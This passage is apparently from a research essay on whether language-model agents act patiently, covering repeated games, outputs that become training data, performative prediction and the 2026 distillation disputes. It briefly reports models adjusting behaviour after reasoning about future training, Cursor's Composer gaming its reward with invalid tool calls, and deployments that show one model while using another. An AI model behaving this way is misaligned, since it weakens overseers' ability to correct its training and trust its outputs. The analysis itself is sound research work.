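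A closer test would put the model in a repeated-action game. In the earlier example, an agent loses 0.2 by choosing the less likely product and gains 0.1 in every later round from what it learns. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains overall if more than two rounds remain after the current one. If a model chose the less likely product with ten rounds left but not with one, and stopped choosing it when nobody could see its action, that would be good evidence of the patience that the economic models assume. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a second treat if they waited, and tracks minute by minute how long language-model agents hold out. This is only a partial version of the test, because waiting for a treat is different from accepting a loss to influence someone.

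Fish and colleagues say it is an open question whether the rates they measured carry over to other contexts. For now, their results are better evidence of how a model will advise a saver than of how it will treat other agents.

### Patience from the prompt and from memory

A user can also tell a model to be patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by instructing them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and asking them to choose between amounts such as 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. The largest possible effect was a change in the implied discount factor from 0.62 to 0.95. Only two models, the reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came near it. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, a small Llama model's answers were scattered, and GPT-4o tended to become less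 patient when told to think of the future.

These models are now old, and later work has found more responsiveness. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents play a donation game, in which a player can give something up to benefit another, and gossip about who was generous. Across discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, most models cooperated more when the factor was higher, especially those that reason before acting. This is better evidence than the choices about money, because the agents accept a loss in the game itself and the return depends on how others react. However, the return comes as favours, so the result doesn't show that agents would accept a loss to gain information in the same way.

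An instruction can set a discount factor without mentioning one. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and classic strategies, and varied the probability that a game would end after each round. If that probability is 10%, a player that maximizes its total expected payoff behaves as if δ were 0.9, even if it doesn't prefer earlier rewards.

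In ordinary deployments, the instruction is more likely to be a goal, with or without a deadline. An agent told to maximise a shop's profit this quarter has a reason to consider profit on every day until the quarter ends. An agent told to keep a service running has no obvious date after which it can ignore the results. Both tasks reward patience, whatever δ the agents were trained with, and a capable model may act patiently as a result.

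Such goals usually outlast a single session, so developers give agents a persistent memory, such as a file of notes that each run reads at the start and updates at the end. Suppose a purchasing agent runs once a day and can see what other companies' agents bought. Today's run could buy a product it thinks is worse in order to see how the others respond, so that tomorrow's run can use the information. This makes sense if today's run is pursuing a goal that tomorrow's purchases also serve, even if it doesn't expect to benefit itself.

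Without the notes, the plan could backfire. A later run would see the odd purchase in the public record and might conclude, like everyone else, that the earlier run had good evidence for the product. Anna's detour works only because she remembers that her signal was −0.42. Persistent memory therefore extends an agent's horizon and also lets later runs interpret the responses to earlier runs' actions.

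### One run, a line of models and the developer

*Why wait?* (2026) traces discounting to three broad origins. It gives the most importance to the risk that an agent won't be able to collect a reward later, because the agent dies or can't act, the environment changes, or the reward spoils. This helps separate three things people may mean when they call an AI system patient.

A single run ends when its task is done, when it uses up its budget, or when somebody stops it. If the run has a 2% chance of ending after each action, the agent should give rewards at its next action a weight of 0.98, which gives it a horizon of about 50 actions. But this applies only to rewards that depend on the run still going. If the agent's goal is for the user's project to succeed, that can happen after the run ends, so a short run doesn't necessarily make the agent myopic about the project.

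A line of models, such as successive versions of the same assistant, lasts for years. One version can affect the next through the data it leaves behind, but neither next-token prediction nor credit within an episode rewards the earlier version for doing so. Selection across rounds of training could in principle produce this behaviour anyway, as in the unit tests, but it would work slowly with only a few releases a year. A version could also have preferences about what its successor is like. This isn't far-fetched, because experimenters have seen some models reason about how future training would change them and adjust their behaviour in response. But that evidence falls far short of showing that a line of models acts as one patient agent.

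The developer is the easiest to call patient because it plans years ahead. Its patience affects a run only through the rewards, instructions and memory it provides, which need not match its own outlook. A company with a ten-year plan can deploy a model that considers only the current reply. An agent can also be more patient than its developer, for example if a firm that will close next month leaves it running with a goal that has no end date.

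This makes behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a company tells its agent to make an odd purchase and record how its rivals' agents respond. The agent may give no weight to the future and still buy the worse product, because following the instruction is the best it can do now. Someone who reads the log would see a detour like Anna's and might mistake the company's patience for the agent's.

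## Whether outputs that become training data form a repeated game

In the repeated-action games described so far, the other agents see a choice by the next round. But for an output to have an effect as training data, the developer has to store it, keep it after filtering and train a model on it, and the training has to change what that model does. If this almost never happens, even a very patient agent has no more reason to give up its myopic action than an agent that acts once.

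### From an output to a later model's behaviour

A habit can pass from a model's outputs into training data and on to later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why successive ChatGPT models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that unintentionally tended to score answers higher if they contained such words. The model used these words more during training, outputs containing them went into fine-tuning data, and the words spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 launched without the setting and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

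OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. So the influence of outputs can outlast the setting that produced them, at least until someone notices. But these outputs came from training runs, and a reward had made them common, so a single answer to a single user is much less likely to have this kind of influence.

The developer may never store the answer, for example because a business customer's contract forbids it. Filters then remove most of what is left, at least for web text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran pages with ordinary reader comments through a standard set of filters, and about 7% survived. Filters may also favour text that sounds like a model wrote it. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French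 language models, notes that one quality filter behind the open OLMo 2 models was trained partly on model-written instructions as examples of good text.

An output that passes the filter joins millions of other documents, many of them old. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compares what developers had disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. It concludes that developers usually reuse some earlier data at each update and add new material from the web. Later stages of training can then override what the new model learned from this data.

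Outputs sometimes become training data within hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle turns billions of tokens of interactions into rewards, then updates, tests and deploys the model. But the signal is so noisy that training makes progress only with large batches. A user's reaction to one answer is therefore a tiny part of what shapes the next version.

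Outputs also reach training data through the web, which is a slower but growing route. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026, 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It is 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. A developer that scrapes the web therefore trains on a lot of model output without choosing to, though that output comes from many different models.

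### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard framework for a model that changes the data on which its developer later evaluates or retrains it. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it produces, so that retraining on that data gives the same model back. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each model is measured on the data it produces itself.

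Suppose a video site predicts that people will watch a video for θ minutes. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the average watching time z is 1 + 0.2θ. The site's loss is

θ²/2 − zθ.

Myopic retraining treats the data as fixed each time, and the best prediction for fixed data is the average of z. With no prediction in place, the average is 1, so the first model predicts 1. That raises the average to 1.2, so the second model predicts 1.2, which raises the average to 1.24. The predictions converge to 1.25, where the prediction equals the average it produces.

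A learner that accounts for its own influence substitutes 1 + 0.2θ for z before minimising. Its expected loss is then 0.3θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The average watching time there is 1.33, so the learner minimises its expected loss by predicting too much.

These are the two extremes of patience. Suppose the data in each round depend on the previous round's model. A slightly higher θ now makes the current prediction worse but increases watching time in the next round. At the steady value, the two effects balance:

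θ − (1 + 0.2θ) = δ × 0.2θ, so θ = 1 / (0.8 − 0.2δ).

| Discount factor δ | Prediction θ | Average watching time | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.781 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.29 | −0.816 |
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 1.32 | −0.832 |
| Close to 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.833 |

A learner whose prediction has settled at 1.25 is in a similar position to Anna near her threshold. If it raises its prediction by 0.1 for one round, it loses 0.005 in that round and gains 0.025 in the next. Smaller increases have a better ratio of gain to loss, so some increase is worthwhile for any δ above zero.

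The gap between 1.25 and 1.67 depends on the loss. The site's loss equals half the squared prediction error minus z²/2, so it falls when people watch longer. If the loss were only the squared error and the spread of watching times didn't change, 1.25 would be the best prediction at every level of patience. A patient learner behaves differently only if it both influences the data and benefits from the change.

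Sometimes a learner can benefit from its influence just by making the outcome easier to predict. In a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model's prediction makes the coin more lopsided, which makes it easier to predict. With a baseline chance of heads of 70% and the same 0.2 influence, retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which matches the true chance. A learner that takes its influence into account predicts 83%. The true chance is then only 77%, but the average squared error is slightly lower than with the 75% prediction.

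Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of reducing loss "learning" and "steering". In the video example, moving from 1.25 to 1.67 raises the loss on the old data by 0.087, but steering the data lowers the loss by 0.139.

All of this is negligible when predictions have little influence on the data. If each extra predicted minute added 0.001 minutes of watching instead of 0.2, retraining would settle at 1.001 and the optimum would be 1.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data depend weakly enough on the model. For suitable losses, that point is close to the optimum when the influence is small.

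If the influence is strong, retraining can make the predictions grow without limit. With a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 0.2, they would go 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a penalty on large predictions prevents this. The predictions then converge to values proportional to the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, such as each video's quality. So a model's initial predictions may have no lasting effect, even if the model has a lot of influence.

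### Showing people one model and using another

In the video example, the learner has to make a bad prediction to change the data. An institution can avoid the resulting loss by showing people one model and using another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that an institution can achieve a lower loss this way than with any single model. It gives the example of an airline that attracts customers with one set of prices on comparison sites and charges another on its own site.

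Suppose the video site can publish any prediction up to 2 and privately use a different one. It publishes 2, which raises the average watching time to 1.4, and uses 1.4 itself. Its loss is −0.98, better than any in the table. Anna couldn't do this because her choice was both her bet on the state and the only thing Ben saw. When a company can publish one prediction and use another, it loses almost nothing by misleading others, so it needs very little patience for this to be worthwhile.

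Changing the data can also make them harder to learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an employment agency that predicts who will stay unemployed and sends those people on training courses. The more people it sends, the weaker the guarantee on how well a model trained on a sample will predict for the whole population. The guarantee is for the worst case, so actual predictions may be more accurate. Anna's detour, by contrast, got her more information.

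Performative prediction has no equivalent of Ben. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the optimum to a game in which a leader commits to a model and a population responds. The learner wants to change how the population behaves, not to find out what it knows. The 1.67 in the example therefore shows that patience can matter when outputs become data, but not that the resulting game is social learning.

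### How long a model's influence lasts

Hardt also calculates how fast a model's influence fades when each new language model trains on a mix of real text and text from its predecessor. If a share λ of the text comes from the predecessor, each round multiplies the difference between the model and the real text by λ.

Suppose people end a certain kind of letter with "Best wishes" half the time, and the first model does so 90% of the time, an excess of 40 percentage points. If λ is 0.24, the share of web pages that contain AI text, the excess falls to 9.6 points in the second model, 2.3 in the third and 0.6 in the fourth. Even these figures probably overstate a single model's influence, because many models contributed to those pages.

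Keeping old data slows the decline. Suppose the developer keeps everything, including the data that gave the first model its habit, and each round adds as much text as the original set contained, with 24% of the added text coming from the current model. The excess is still 15 points after three rounds and 7 after ten. If no new real text is added, the excess never shrinks.

The calculation assumes that people keep writing as before. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a loop in which outputs change what users like, and users' preferences then determine which outputs go into retraining. If people pick up "Best wishes" from the model, the real text will contain it too.

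Experiments show that a model's influence on later models can survive filtering and many generations of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a small language model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only answers made of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process with each new model for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the model without fine-tuning never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

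This is close to a best case for influence. Each model's fine-tuning data came entirely from its predecessor, and the experimenters chose two of the three starting models because many of those models' answers passed the filter. When the experimenters removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activations still showed a trace of the preference. Most of these experiments also use copies of a single base model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models with different architectures and training data.

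Developers also train on model-written text deliberately, and researchers have mostly asked whether this harms the new model. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to half synthetic data, and found that larger models tolerate more synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that there is little large-scale evidence of "model collapse", the severe decline that some theorists predict. But a model can perform well and still pick up its predecessor's habits.

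An agent that wanted to use its influence would also have to predict the direction of the effect. Vu and colleagues found that models trained on each other's outputs can pick up concepts missing from their own data, but also tend to become more alike. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that each retrain on real data and both models' outputs. When a model trains only on real data and its own outputs, letting people pick the outputs they prefer brings it closer to their preferences. But when two models train on each other's outputs, more selection for one can leave it further from those preferences in the long run, because the selection also changes the other model, whose outputs the first then trains on.

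### Checking the assumptions of the game

Patience can matter as it does for Anna only if the same player is still there later, it gains from what others then do, they respond to its actions, and it can see and use their response.

| | Agents in one deployment | Successive models from one developer | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same player persists | Yes, during a run, or longer with memory | The developer does; a model version usually doesn't | Yes |
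| Gains from others' later actions | Yes, if they reveal something useful | The developer does; training gives the version no credit for them | Usually loses when the rival improves |
| Others' actions respond to its own | Directly, though weakly in a large group | Barely to one output, more to a common habit | If the rival trains on its outputs |
| Sees and uses the response | Yes, if it can read their actions | The developer does, through tests and logs | Partly, through the rival's products |

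Agents in a single deployment can meet all four conditions without anyone retraining a model. They are most likely to fall short on how much each agent influences the others. One surprising choice may change everyone's mind in a team of four, but one more purchase hardly matters if the other agents see only a popularity count based on 50,000 purchases.

A model version whose outputs train its successor usually meets only one of the conditions. It has some influence on the successor's behaviour, but that influence alone gives it no incentive to act differently. OpenAI's models affected their successors' vocabulary for several generations, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of them benefited.

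This would be less clear if tasks became longer and training loops shorter. An agent that works for ten hours could still be running after two of Cursor's updates. If it then handed part of its job to the updated model, it could in principle benefit from a change that its own earlier outputs helped cause, though they would have contributed very little to that change.

The developer is a better candidate for the patient player. It stays in business, tests the new model and profits from it. But it can read its own logs, so it doesn't need a detour like Anna's to find out what its earlier model learned. Its influence over users matters more, since it may gain by steering what they do, as the video site does.

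### Comparing the loss with the influence

A rough condition helps to show when influence is large enough to matter. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature. A deviation pays only if

immediate loss < δ × p × e × g,

where p is the chance that the later learner trains on the output, e is how far this moves the learner towards the desired behaviour (from 0 to 1), and g is what a complete move would be worth to whoever is deviating. Here δ is the weight on the time when the later learner acts. If any of the four is zero, the deviation can't pay.

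Suppose 100,000 users each send a model 100 requests, then send its successor 100 more. The developer trains the successor on a random tenth of the model's 10 million answers, which gives a million logs. A certain deviation makes an answer worse by 0.01. If every log contained the deviation, each of the successor's answers would be better by 0.05. Suppose also that each log containing it contributes an equal share of that improvement, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9.

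| Who deviates | Whose gain counts | Immediate loss | p | e | g | δ × p × e × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Its own user's | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 5 | 0.00000045 |
| Every copy | All users' | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| One run | All users' | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 500,000 | 0.045 |

If a run deviates and only its own user's gain counts, the gain is about 1/22,000 of the loss. No plausible amount of patience would make the gain exceed the loss, since raising δ from 0.9 to 1 increases the gain by only a ninth. But if every copy deviates and all users' gains count, the gain is 4.5 times the loss.

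The difference depends on whose benefit each run optimizes for. The number of copies alone can't explain it, because ten million worse answers also do ten million times as much harm as one. If each run optimizes only for its own user, none of them deviates, although all the users would be better off if every run did. This is Banerjee's herd externality again, with users of the next model in place of the diners further back in the queue.

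The last row suggests that even a single run would deviate if it cared about all users, but this assumes that one log in a million has its full proportional effect. The effect could be zero if the filter drops unusual answers or later training overrides rare ones. The run would also have to know which change would help, which Zhang and colleagues' results suggest can be hard to work out.

Training can produce a shared deviation without any run doing this calculation, because it adjusts the weights that all copies use. For instance, Cursor used to discard any of Composer's training examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Training probably made valid but failing attempts less common, and invalid calls, which carried no penalty,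 took their place.

In this case a shared policy changed which of its outputs counted as training data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Another quirk in the rewards led Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor changed the reward after noticing through monitoring that edits were becoming rarer. Neither habit required patience, since the policy avoided the penalty in the same round of training.

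A policy would become patient in this way only if something favoured it for how the next version behaves. Selection between versions could do that, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and a five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750 rounds of selection a year. But Cursor describes a single line of versions with a check for regressions, which is weak selection. A company could test for the effect with context swapping, which means training two lines of versions on each other's interactions. It would then check whether a habit that lowers the current reward disappears.

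## Developers who restrict outputs that rivals could train on

A company that sells access to a language model can be patient even if a single run of the model is not. It also decides how much of the model's work customers see, and it has a motive to withhold some because a rival could train on whatever is shown. In 2026 American developers accused Chinese rivals of copying their models this way on a large scale.

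### What a rival learns from answers and from reasoning

To distil a model, a rival only needs to be able to send it questions. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set out the usual procedure. The rival sends a long list of questions to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores each question with its response. It then trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the responses by minimising

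−Σ log P(next token | question, response so far),

summed over every token of every response. P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, gives the student much more to imitate than the answer alone. Suppose the question is what 12 pens cost at $2 for a pack of three. If the response is just "$8", the student has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step. If the trace first works out that 12 pens make four packs, the student can learn two easy steps and learn to take them in order. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 81% of four-step problems, even if it could almost never solve them in one step.

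Ma and colleagues say that others increasingly try to distil the reasoning of leading models because reasoning traces are a richer training signal than questions and answers alone.

In the economic models' terms, a final answer is like an action, and a trace is close to the private signal behind it. Groups that share signals learn far faster than groups that see only actions, so a developer that sells answers but hides traces leaves its rivals to learn the slower way. The comparison is loose, since a student model acquires skills rather than evidence about one hidden fact.

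Hiding traces also doesn't stop a rival from asking the teacher to score the student's answers and using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The score is the teacher's final answer, so the developer can't hide it without making the product useless for grading.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the attribution on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the lab's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

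The numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
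|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

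That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory (2026). It names six firms, five of them also on Anthropic's list, and describes distillation as the core of their AI development.

These counts measure traffic, which is a poor guide to how much a rival's model improved. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures. The dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows how hard the question is to settle. The NSA, CISA and FBI state in their advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher and co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought it almost impossible to train such a strong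 model on Fable 5 so quickly.

The accused companies have said little. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from the first three labs the day after the accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, noted that Alibaba didn't respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June.

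The Chinese government first responded directly after the accusations about K3, when its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides the statement in English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

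### Where ordinary practice ends

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects that rivals distilled its models without permission, through fake accounts and from a country where it doesn't sell access.

Critics reply that Anthropic also took material without asking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that sceptical commentators online brought up Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and a separate case over content from Reddit. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the labs did what Anthropic alleges.

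American companies also build on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build Composer 2, and that the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so neither company needed fake accounts to get access.

The line is harder to draw when a lab never queries the teacher model itself. Chinese customers who want Claude often buy it from resellers, whose prices Uren puts as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones. One way resellers can afford this is by selling logs of their customers' conversations to model makers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought such transcripts. A student model trained on them learns from conversations people had for their own reasons, much as the agents in the economic models learn from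 choices that others made for themselves.

### What developers hold back

Contract terms let a developer forbid certain uses of its outputs without withholding anything from honest customers, but they work only against violators the developer can identify and punish. Watermarks could help identify them. Ma and colleagues hid an arbitrary association in a tenth of a teacher model's traces and then tested whether other models had learned it. With most student models, five test questions were enough to detect copying almost every time, with no false alarms. But proof of copying is of limited use against a company that courts in the developer's country can't reach.

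Developers can limit who gets any outputs at all. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, bans accounts that it links to distillation, and can require suspicious users to verify their identity. The resale market weakens these limits. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that got banned. Uren expects resellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. US export controls on Fable came close to a ban for a time. Uren thinks they probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the model.

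A developer can also sell a model's answers but withhold its reasoning. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) argues that the threat of distillation gives developers a reason to summarise reasoning traces and hide token probabilities, the likelihoods the model assigned to each possible next word. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, and encrypts the original. Anthropic believes this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, but gives no measurement. Some labs got around earlier versions of these protections, so the summaries slow rivals down at best.

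The most aggressive response is to deliberately give some customers worse outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This goes beyond withholding information, because the rival trains on answers the developer knows are worse than the model's real ones.

### What protection does to students and to users

Researchers have tried to write traces that people can use but student models can't learn from. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite the teacher's traces, and searched for the rewriting instructions that harmed students most. Rewriting cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of maths problems. More capable students lost more accuracy, and those that paraphrased the traces before training on them did even worse.

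The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on one set of problems and 22% on the other, but the rewriting model was much larger than the teacher and corrected its mistakes. A developer that wants to protect its best model usually has no better one to correct it, so it might not be able to protect that model without losing accuracy. The experiments also covered only small student models that imitate a single teacher's responses. A rival that mixes several teachers, or uses them as graders, might lose much less.

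Other methods have more visible drawbacks. The method in *Antidistillation Sampling* changes the probabilities the teacher uses to pick each word. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that this often makes traces ungrammatical or repetitive, and that a rival method makes them jump between topics. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds that stronger protection also often comes with notable drops in answer accuracy. The gentler method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) keeps the information in the trace but changes its form, for example by removing the model's asides to itself. Ma and colleagues judge that it preserves meaning better but gives little protection.

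Accuracy scores also don't measure all of the harm to users. Someone who reads a trace to check an answer, or to learn how to solve the problem, needs the reasoning itself to be good. If a developer rewrites the reasoning in a way that makes it less useful to a student model, it may become less useful to that person too.

Altered answers can also reach ordinary customers. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 90% of these and 1% of ordinary accounts. Out of 10,000 accounts, it flags 90 distillers and 99 ordinary customers, so more than half of those who get altered answers are ordinary customers. Better detection would reduce that share, but distillers who send their requests through ordinary customers' accounts are harder to detect.

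### Competition and safety

Anthropic gave several reasons in February. One is commercial, because distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Another is safety, since a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines US limits on chip exports to China, which it supports. OpenAI and Google joined the accusations that month. According to Uren's summary, all three companies complained of losing intellectual property, which is mainly a commercial grievance.

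It's difficult to tell from Anthropic's behaviour which reason matters most. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it trained on had little to do with either. If so, a developer that cares only about safety would hide the reasoning on everything, even spreadsheets, and so would one that cares only about profit.

Safeguards can also protect a developer's lead without being designed to. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. So a developer's restrictions may partly divert copying to its competitors' models. If several models are about equally good, a rival can train on whichever reveals the most, so developers gain little by revealing less.

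The two motives lead to different predictions about when the restrictions will end. A developer that restricts outputs to protect its lead has no reason to continue once rivals have caught up, but one that fears misuse may still have a reason, at least while it thinks that some people who want the dangerous abilities don't have them yet.

### Revenue now and imitation later

A developer can't avoid the problem by revealing nothing, because customers pay for outputs. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use, but a model that nobody can use earns nothing from customers. (This isn't evidence about why Anthropic limits access to Mythos.)

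Suppose a developer earns 100 a month while its model is ahead and 40 once a rival has caught up. If it shows full traces, the rival catches up after six months. If it shows only summaries, some customers leave and it earns 95 a month, but its lead lasts nine months. After those nine months it can show the traces again, and it earns 40 a month under either plan.

The summaries cost the developer 5 a month for six months and then bring in an extra 55 a month for three. A developer with δ = 0 would show the full traces. The summaries are worthwhile if δ is above about 0.70 a month, and a company with a lower δ would value a dollar next year at less than two cents. With δ close to 1, they would be worthwhile even if they extended the lead by only 17 days. But if resellers' logs helped the rival so much that the summaries extended the lead by just one week, the developer would give up 30 to earn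 about 13.

Restricting outputs that rivals could train on is withholding in the full sense, and a myopic developer wouldn't do it. But unlike Anna, the developer isn't trying to learn anything from the other player. It is more like the shopkeepers on one street or traders in a prediction market, who compete with each other, so its behaviour is almost no evidence about patient agents that don't compete.

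### Why some developers publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights seems to do the opposite of restricting outputs. Anyone can then run the model, read its full traces and token probabilities, and train on as many outputs as they like. Moonshot publishes its weights, though it also wants to make money. Fortune reports that it has annual recurring revenue of over $200 million, and that K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

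The example above suggests one reason a developer might publish its weights. Suppose a developer is behind and earns 40 a month. The leaders have little to learn from its outputs, so hiding them would drive away some customers without extending any lead. A patient developer in this position loses little by being open, and may gain users who would otherwise choose a stronger closed model. It can also charge for running the model, since many customers would rather pay for that than run it themselves. This is only a guess about motives, and a developer might also publish its weights out of conviction or because its investors earn money elsewhere.

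If the explanation is right, openness isn't a sign of short-sightedness, and we would expect a developer to become less open as it takes the lead. A developer that published its best model while clearly ahead and expecting to stay ahead would be evidence against the explanation. Openness also helps competitors who are level or behind, as Thinking Machines' use of Kimi shows, so even a developer that trails the leaders gives up some advantage by being open.

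### What to assume about the model and its developer

None of this requires the deployed model to look ahead. Claude summarises its reasoning because Anthropic set it up to do so. A modeller can treat the model as myopic during a run and attribute the patience to the developer, who chooses what to reveal and to whom.

Whether a developer summarizes a model's outputs or alters them affects what an observer can infer. A summary leaves a lot out but still reflects what the model worked out, while an answer altered for a suspected distiller may not reflect it at all. If a log contains altered answers, a reader who assumes that every output is the model's best answer will draw the wrong conclusions, even if each run was perfectly myopic.

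Rivals can also adapt to altered answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already check the quality of responses to detect such countermeasures. Anna's detour worked because Ben thought she was a myopic player, and altered answers likewise work only if the rival believes they are genuine. Subtle changes are therefore least likely to work when the rival can test the output, for example by running computer code and discarding whatever fails.

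## What people and language-model agents do when they see each other's choices

Experimenters can directly observe how agents behave, which we can't infer from how far ahead their developer plans. They let people or language models see each other's choices and record what they do next. The participants may be making a myopic best response, trying and failing to make one, or being patient. Most of these experiments can't detect patience, because they give each agent only one turn or never vary what it could gain by influencing the others.

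### People guessing the colour of an urn

The best human benchmark is the urn experiment of Agranov and colleagues. In it, 606 people each played ten games of twenty rounds, with signals that were right 60% of the time. Some saw only their own signals, while others also saw what everyone in their group had guessed in earlier rounds.

People who saw the guesses were right more often in round 13 than people who didn't were in round 20. Seeing the guesses raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the first half of a game and nearly 10 in the second.

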